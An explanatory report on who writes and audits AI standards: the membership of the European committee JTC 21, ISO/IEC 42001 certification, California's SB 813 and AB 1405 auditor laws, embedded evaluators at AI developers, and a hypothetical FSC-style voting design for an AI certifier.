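CEN and CENELEC consist of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that agrees on a national position, which a delegation then presents and votes for in JTC 21. Individual experts draft the standards in working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers rather than their country.

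A company with offices in twelve countries can pay to join twelve mirror committees and help shape the positions of more than a third of the national bodies. In FSC, a company that signed up twelve subsidiaries would take voting weight only from other members of the economic chamber. EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in European standard-setting on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but none has a vote.

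### How many members work for companies

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore relied on LinkedIn and other public pages. It identified 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members.

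| Members identified | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38 |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16 |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9 |
| Others | 29 | 20 |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one, while Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. Consultants do not have to say publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. One expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries, who turned out to "all have the same line manager".

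The national committees that publish their membership have a similar makeup. In Britain, which still takes part after leaving the EU, 2 of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national body's agreed position.

The European Commission disputes the impression of industry control. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also argued that industry has to be heavily involved because the work is highly technical and companies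 are the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 applied the conflict-of-interest rules of the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part.

The two counts may be closer than they look. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had called themselves independents, people who don't come from companies would make up 62 per cent of that list. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on an internal platform, whose membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

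Head counts also understate the influence of the groups without a vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. But these groups have much less money than a large technology company. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, for standards on every subject, not just AI. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that large corporations usually have a resource advantage, even when non-profit groups mobilise everything they can.

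Small companies complain too. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), one of whom sits on the board of the German AI Association, found that participation and influence in the committees were unbalanced. They expected the cost of compliance to keep start-ups out of the market. A single economic chamber would group small companies with Microsoft and IBM, so it would not resolve their complaint.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had not acted improperly and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to work more openly. FSC does not publish its votes by chamber, but it does publish the names of membership applicants.

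### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by August 2025, but by April they had postponed them to 2026, according to Euronews (2025). Part of the delay came from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. JTC 21 eventually went through the international text line by line and departed from it where the Act required something different.

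The companies did not get what they wanted, which counts against the idea that they control the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected them of deliberately causing delays, but offered no proof. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delays to the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, requirements in the Act that have no precedent, and the time a large and diverse committee takes to agree.

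In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC assigned six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, because the experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers can spare them, and one officer of a national committee said that at most five people actually write the standards.

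The EU then changed the law with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which refers to the late standards in its opening recitals and gives most high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the second new deadline. Opponents of a stricter rule in FSC have to vote it down, but in JTC 21 slow drafting was enough to postpone the obligations.

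The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects of the other standards. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, so many will use these standards without an outside audit.

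The rules on who takes part may also change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one, which gives the four non-voting organisations their right to take part.

### The certificate that companies can already buy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard was not good enough for the AI Act, but companies already buy certificates against it, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. The members of ISO and IEC are also national bodies, and a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired their AI committee when Corporate Europe Observatory looked into it. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor on the same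 subject. The civil society groups accredited in Europe have no automatic right to attend the international committee.

The certificate covers a management system. The company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct its failings. It decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, and can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it explains why. The auditor checks that the company does all this, but does not test how its models behave. A developer whose chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice could in principle keep its certificate if it has recorded the risk, judged it tolerable and reviewed that judgement on schedule.

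Hallensleben said that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products. This distinction resembles Meidinger's contrast between FSC and ISO's environmental standards. The Commission also objected that, in its reading, the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights.

Certifying procedures has some merit because developers release new models every few months. Test results for one version may be of little use in judging the next, whereas a good testing procedure applies to all of them. But a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe also needs its test results.

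ISO does not issue certificates or license those who do. A company seeking a certificate hires a certification body, and national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check whether that body is competent. They use a general standard for auditors of management systems and, since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers what auditors of AI management need to know. These accreditors do the same job as ASI does in forestry, but they are separate from ISO, which writes the standard. This protects them from pressure to enlarge the scheme, but it also means that ISO cannot discipline a careless auditor. A firm can also sell certificates without any accreditation, so a buyer has to check whether the certifier is accredited. California has instead chosen to have the state designate AI auditors.

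The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as in forestry. Gujarat's repeat checks would be hard to apply here because most of the evidence is documents and interviews.

### Seats without rules

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss and publish good practice. Apple soon joined, and universities, foundations and civil liberties groups also became members. The founders promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, which would formally give outsiders far more power than they have at JTC 21. But the board governs an organisation that publishes research and voluntary guidance. No auditor checks whether members follow the guidance, and the Partnership issues no certificate that it could withdraw if they don't.

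Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also cited its call for a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance. Access Now gave up only a place in a discussion, unlike Greenpeace, which lost a vote that could help block a binding rule when it left FSC.

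Equal seats would probably have mattered more if the partnership could have expelled a company for ignoring its guidance. But the companies might not have joined under that rule, whereas FSC had retailers such as B&Q pressing for a credible label.

### Whether standards bodies can keep up

Even a balanced committee may be the wrong place to settle some questions about AI. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and members of rival institutions. They sought this mix because those who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

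The study concentrates on harmful bias in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Interviewees thought well of the international standards bodies' reputation and procedures, but described four difficulties:

- Few organisations adopt international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance.
- Some interests struggle to take part.
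- Questions such as what counts as fair depend on values, and countries disagree about them.
- The technology is complex and changes faster than committees can agree.

Roberts and Ziosi also explain why a buyer like B&Q may be hard to find in AI. Large retailers can make their suppliers get certified because they buy so much of one kind of product. Customers in every sector use the same general-purpose AI models, so no single group of buyers has comparable power. Governments may be the closest substitute, a role the British timber advisers played for PEFC and SFI.

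Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and leave "leading-edge" technical specifications to newer, faster institutions working in partnership with them. A traditional body might, for example, set rules for keeping records of incidents, while a newer one worked out how to test whether a model deceives its evaluators. This division of labour is sensible, given how slowly FSC's national standards are drafted. But it would leave the hardest safety questions to the newer institutions, whose membership would then matter more than JTC 21's. Some of them, such as the Frontier Model Forum, are industry groups.

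Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more optimistic. They argue that voluntary standards, written in open bodies with many kinds of participant, are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict because democratic procedures take time and the people with the most technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's. They therefore consider it unfair to reject private standards for falling short of an ideal that no government could reach either. Compared with ordinary regulation, they say, private standards draw on more expertise, adapt faster, work across borders more easily and let people try several approaches at once.

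The comparison with real governments is right, but much of their case rests on the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Roberts and Ziosi make a distinction that weakens this evidence. Companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, because a phone that ignores the network's standard cannot make calls. They usually need a law, a demanding customer or a threat to their reputation before they adopt standards that protect other people from harm. AI safety standards are mostly of this second kind, as are forestry standards.

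JTC 21 does not seem to have been fast either. Its first standard came more than three years after the Commission's request of May 2023, partly because the text had to be fitted to a law that was still changing. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that industry can capture standards bodies, but think careful design and government support can control the risk. The best evidence for this from JTC 21 is that ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the European standard. But the Commission could refuse it only because the EU had given the standards legal force, and nobody would have had that power in a purely voluntary scheme.

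## Outside auditors for AI: California's SB 813 and evaluators inside AI companies

Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the risks of AI systems, but no company has to hire one. An earlier version of the bill gave companies a much stronger reason to take part, because a certificate would have protected them from lawsuits. Some AI developers have let outside evaluators into their offices without any law requiring it.

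### A certificate that blocked lawsuits

Before it became an AI bill, SB 813 concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the digest of every version. State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, replaced the whole text in March 2025.

Under the new text, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). Each MRO would write its own plan for judging risks and certify the AI models and applications that satisfied it. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence in court unless the defendant had intended the harm.

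The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), criticised this defence, pointing out that it covered anyone who used the certified product, as well as its developer. In the analysis's example, a company buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The company would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since it is hard to prove that somebody intended a harm they knew nothing about.

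Suppose a developer could fix a fault for $2 million, and leaving it creates a 5 per cent chance of an accident for which a court would award $100 million. Under ordinary law, leaving the fault costs the developer an expected $5 million in damages, so fixing it saves money. With the certificate as a complete defence, the developer owes no damages and saves $2 million by not fixing the fault.

The staff also expected MROs to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Forestry certifiers have the same incentive, but their certificates do not free a logging company from liability for the damage it does. The attorney general could not modify an MRO's plan, and each MRO would audit its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of bodies qualified to become MROs. With so few, competition might be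 less likely to lower standards, but each MRO would have great power over what counted as safe.

A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill made a reasonable argument that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could write strong standards while still answering to the government. But their argument supported the MROs more than the immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that an injured person should not lose the right to sue if the MRO's standards were poor.

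Industry groups also opposed the bill, for nearly the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, worried that MROs would exclude companies and their practical knowledge. Both the consumer lawyers and the companies the bill would have shielded therefore opposed it, and only Fathom and 21 individuals were on record in support.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. If this halved the victim's chance of winning in the example above, leaving the fault in place would cost the developer an expected $2.5 million. The developer would still save money by fixing that fault, but not one that cost $3 million to fix.

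European companies that follow an approved AI standard also get a presumption, but the European Commission reviews the standard first. In California the presumption would have rested on a private body's own plan.

The presumption did not last either. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that it could lead to more complex trials, at a cost of about $10,500 a day in court staff time. The committee held the bill that May, perhaps partly because of the cost. McNerney revived the bill without the presumption in January 2026.

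### Seven seats, then none

Under the January 2026 version of the bill, a new state commission would have chosen the auditors, now renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would still have certified products and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In an argument for the bill quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compared IVOs with the bodies that set American accounting rules and with LEED, the green building system that FSC and SFI fought over.

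LEED's points give builders a reason to ask for certified wood, but AI developers would have gained nothing definite from an IVO's certificate once the bill no longer offered legal protection. TechNet then complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", although it had also opposed the earlier version, which had a very strong one.

The version that came closest to FSC's model appeared that June. A seven-member commission would itself have written two levels of standard, a minimum based on state law and an advanced standard for safer systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the seats:

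- a large business that develops or uses AI;
- a small one;
- an academic who studies AI safety;
- civil society;
- workers;
- the president of the state accountancy board;
- the attorney general.

Business had two of the seven seats, a little less than the third that FSC's economic chamber holds. But the bill did not require a majority within each interest group, so any four members could presumably have outvoted the other three. Neither the business members nor the members for civil society and workers could have vetoed a standard they considered too strict or too weak.

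The larger difference was that FSC's chambers elect their own directors, while the Governor would have appointed five of these seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, asked for the legislature to make some of the appointments. McNerney agreed to let legislative leaders appoint the members for civil society and workers, and gave the accountancy board president's seat to a practising accountant. The Governor would still have appointed four of the seven.

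The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber has a point, since FSC leaves the details of its standards to national groups for the same reason. The Assembly committee's staff suggested that working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the commission. In late August McNerney removed the commission and kept the working groups. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

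| Version | Who would choose the outside bodies | What they would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI products | Complete defence unless the harm was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI products | Court presumes the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | State commission | Certify AI products | None |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess products against the advanced standard | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
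| September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What SB 813 requires

An IVO is an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs, application requirements and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same model quite differently. Certificates no longer appear in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

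The law expressly does not require any developer or user of AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The payment rule is the most relevant to the forestry record. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. A company therefore can't offer $500,000 for a favourable report and $100,000 for a critical one, but it can pay $300,000 for a critical report and hire another IVO the following year. Switching auditors in this way is the serious problem in forestry. The Gujarat experiment dealt with it by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, and the California law includes neither measure.

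The law gives the agency some power over bad auditors. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. This makes the agency an accreditor like ASI, except that the law doesn't require it to check anything in person. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include any audit results, so officials might have trouble finding out which IVOs approve everything.

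In court, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. In the earlier example, if the audit made a victim's case 10 per cent less likely to succeed, leaving the fault unfixed would still cost the developer an expected $4.5 million. Companies therefore have a modest reason to get an audit and still have a reason to fix faults. This rule is close to what the consumer lawyers said courts could already do.

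The law requires the agency to publish criteria for auditors but does not clearly require it to adopt a standard for AI systems. The working groups give their views on "the identification of standards", and a court may have to decide whether a standard they favour counts under this provision.

The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are in a separate list of nine kinds of body that the agency consults "as appropriate". The law doesn't limit working groups to the two required kinds of member, so officials could invite a trade union, but they don't have to.

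Requiring competitors is sensible up to a point, because an engineer from one company will probably notice if another's proposal suits only its own products. But competitors can share an interest in cheap audits, and the law doesn't limit how many of a group's members they may provide or specify how a group reaches its conclusions. The groups advise the agency, which makes the decisions and reports their findings to the legislature. The engineers therefore have less formal power than FSC's economic chamber, and the unions have much less than FSC's social chamber.

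### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

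SB 813 lets qualified auditors seek a special status, while AB 1405 sets minimum rules for everyone who does this work. A registered auditor may not:

- have a financial, business or other relationship likely to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count;
- audit a system that it helped to design or run;
- assign someone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

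Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes to work for a client can apply as soon as the audit ends. FSC's critics raised a similar worry when APRIL hired its former head. AI companies can also offer salaries that few auditing firms could match.

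The auditor must give the company a report that includes the results and suggested remedies and notes any important evidence the auditor could not see. Noting the missing evidence is useful because a clean report means little if the auditor never had access to the model. But the law does not require the company or the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, which would help an investigator if something went wrong.

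Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This arrangement is defensible because accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but it will probably give the large accounting firms an advantage over small bodies that know more about AI.

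Anyone may report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. In August 2025, the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

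The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected a separate Californian system to conflict with national and international standards still being developed. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

### A duty without auditors, and auditors without a duty

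By July 2026, California's legislators had tried several times to make AI audits compulsory, without success. They removed audit requirements from the bills on frontier models and companion chatbots that became law, and from another chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. Business groups argued in a letter on AB 1405 that AI auditing barely existed as a profession, with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors. The two new laws address that objection, so they may make it easier to pass a compulsory audit requirement later.

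Illinois made audits compulsory first. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have done so. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report each important failure to comply, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the company publishes a summary.

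OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. It gives the public much more than California's laws do, but developers still hire their own auditors. It also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which the Californian business groups said hardly existed for AI. Once California has designated some IVOs, a developer could sensibly hire one for its Illinois audit.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

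The most thorough outside checks of frontier developers in 2026 came from agreements the developers made voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

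Anthropic chose these evaluators. Its stated criteria include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic says it lets them in because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish a reasoned conclusion. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes.

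An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

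This arrangement is honest but awkward for readers. They learn what METR concluded, that much of the support for it is missing, and what kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have read it differently. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

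Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they shouldn't. A month before the announcement, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had just promised embedded evaluators, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would have to step aside.

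Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the point Gyges stresses, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Gyges's suggestion that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight is less convincing, because a company trying to do that would be unlikely to have let METR announce that most of its best evidence was missing. In Brazil, by contrast, the public learned that Imaflora had overruled its own auditors on the Samise certificate only when outsiders asked.

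METR's social ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked or studied together. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the job. Bringing in evaluators from different fields and letting a second team repeat part of the work would both help.

OpenAI's agreements show how quickly the terms can change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and catch blind spots. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had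 to approve the post. In November 2026, OpenAI also moved to embedded assessors, and it has four.

A company that must approve an evaluator's report has much more power over it than one that can only redact it. It can delay or block the whole report, and readers may never hear of it. With redaction alone, the evaluator can still publish a critical conclusion with some of the evidence blacked out. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed or blocked anything with GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders could not easily tell.

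Redaction can also be lighter than it was in November. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases the report notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot lasted a month and covered a different subject, so it isn't a fair test of whether Anthropic became more secretive. It suggests that the amount of redaction depends heavily on how sensitive the subject is, and AI research methods are probably among these companies' most valuable secrets.

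These agreements may also fall under California's new laws. A 2025 state law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An evaluator who checks whether Anthropic follows its framework is arguably checking compliance with state law, which would make the work a covered audit from 2029. METR would then have to register and meet the independence rules. An evaluator who assesses only how dangerous a model is, with no reference to state law, probably would not have to.

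### How much confidence an audit deserves

An "independent evaluation" of a model may mean that evaluators spent a week with the public chatbot or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to mark the difference. It defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, and ranks audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

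They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, as ASI does in forestry.

An assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, which a buyer needs to know as well as whether the model passed. FSC's label has no equivalent, so the certificate looks the same whether the auditor chose the plots at random or let the company choose them. The higher levels would be hard to reach with the access that companies now allow, because a company that can end an agreement at will can end it when the auditors start to find problems.

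### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed a federal version of California's system. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which also uses the term IVO. According to the Assembly committee's staff, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or discipline those that broke them. Other federal proposals that year included the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

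The draft is much stricter than SB 813. A large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework was good enough. The Center would receive the results and could refer a case to the federal attorney general. Because it would see the results of every audit, the Center could notice if one IVO never found a problem, which California's agency will struggle to do.

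Anthropic published its own proposal for regulation that month, with an essay in which Amodei argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to be tested by a qualified third party, and that regulators should block models that fail. The proposal would require developers to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The company should generally not restrict what the evaluator publishes, except to protect confidential information.

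| | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor can see | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | No | Whatever the company allows | The company |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | All material reasonably necessary | State officials, with a public summary |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Yes, twice a year | Unredacted materials, staff and records | The federal Center, with public summaries of overall findings |
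| Anthropic's June proposal | Yes, regularly | Unredacted risk report and most capable models | The public, without confidential details |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Much of what an employee sees | The public, with redactions |

In every row the developer picks its own evaluator, though a licence would narrow the choice. Anthropic's proposal goes furthest on funding. The company suggests that the government could fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. This is close to the central fund in Gujarat, and it comes from a company that would face the audits. With a pool, evaluators would no longer fear losing a fee, but they would still fear losing access unless someone other than the developer also assigned them.

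## What a chambered certifier for AI would need

California's law and METR's agreements cover who may audit an AI developer, but they give workers, users and rights groups no vote on what the auditor checks. FSC reserves a fixed share of its vote for such groups. Several researchers have asked what AI certification could learn from schemes like FSC.

### Lessons from other certificates

In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals, including a Maltese government scheme that had not yet received an application. Drawing on research into older certificates, they describe two ways certification can fail. A company may get the certificate without meeting the criteria, or it may meet the criteria without producing the intended improvement. Both have happened in forestry, where factories have sold uncertified wood as certified, and certified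 holdings in Mexico cleared about as much forest as similar uncertified ones.

Cihon and colleagues judged that outside certification of organisations would probably be accurate and that self-certification would not. They rated no type of programme better than "medium" at achieving its purpose. They advised relying on criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and having an expert body update the technical ones. They also suggested a sunset clause, which would end a programme if nobody updated its criteria.

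*Informing Emerging AI Certification Programs Through Three Case Studies* (2022), by the Canadian policy researcher Benjamin Faveri, draws on cases from environmental stewardship, food and international banking. It starts from the premise that AI develops faster than legislation, which leaves private governance, and possibly certification, as the alternative. But private bodies can be slow too. FSC's national groups may need four years to write a standard, and the first European standard for the AI Act took more than three.

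Faveri and Auld (2023) compared auditing in biofuels, food safety and data privacy in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*. They concluded that governments cannot assume competent auditors will exist, and that audits may at first be as useful for finding out what companies do as for making them comply. They also cite the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. An auditor had checked the facility against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

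The Certification Working Group, a collaboration between the University of Toronto, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum, reached the conclusion least favourable to FSC's model. Its report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), argues that governments, not standards bodies, should decide what responsible AI should achieve, because only governments have the democratic backing to do so. FSC's members decide such questions themselves, for example when they voted on which cleared land could ever become eligible for a certificate. The group also recommended certificates based on checks of both the company's management and the particular product. This would fix the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors do not test how models behave.

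### Five developers in a chamber

Suppose a new certifier copies FSC's rule, under which a motion needs a majority in each chamber and two thirds of the vote overall. Its three chambers have equal shares of the vote:

- developers of frontier models, of which there are five;
- safety researchers and advocates, with 40 member organisations;
- affected people, with 60 organisations, such as trade unions, consumer associations and rights groups.

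To keep the arithmetic simple, members of a chamber have equal votes and there are no northern and southern halves.

Each developer holds 6.7 per cent of the total vote, twelve times as much as a trade union. Three developers can veto any standard, even if every other member supports it. Two are enough if a third abstains, because abstentions don't count and a two-two tie is not a majority. In a chamber of 124 members, the size of FSC's economic chamber in 1999, a veto would take about 60 votes, which would be harder to coordinate than three.

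The veto would do the most harm when a new certifier is writing its first standard. When a chamber blocks a change to an existing standard, the old one stays in force, but a new certifier has no old standard, so a veto would leave developers with no requirements. FSC avoided this problem because its Principles date from 1994, when business had a quarter of the vote and no veto.

Companies that use AI models in their own products and services, known as deployers, might vote differently from developers because they bear some of the cost when a model fails. Insurers might too, because they pay the claims. Whether these groups weaken the veto depends on which chamber they belong to.

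| Design | What it takes to block a standard if everyone votes |
|---|---|
| Five developers alone in a chamber | Three developers |
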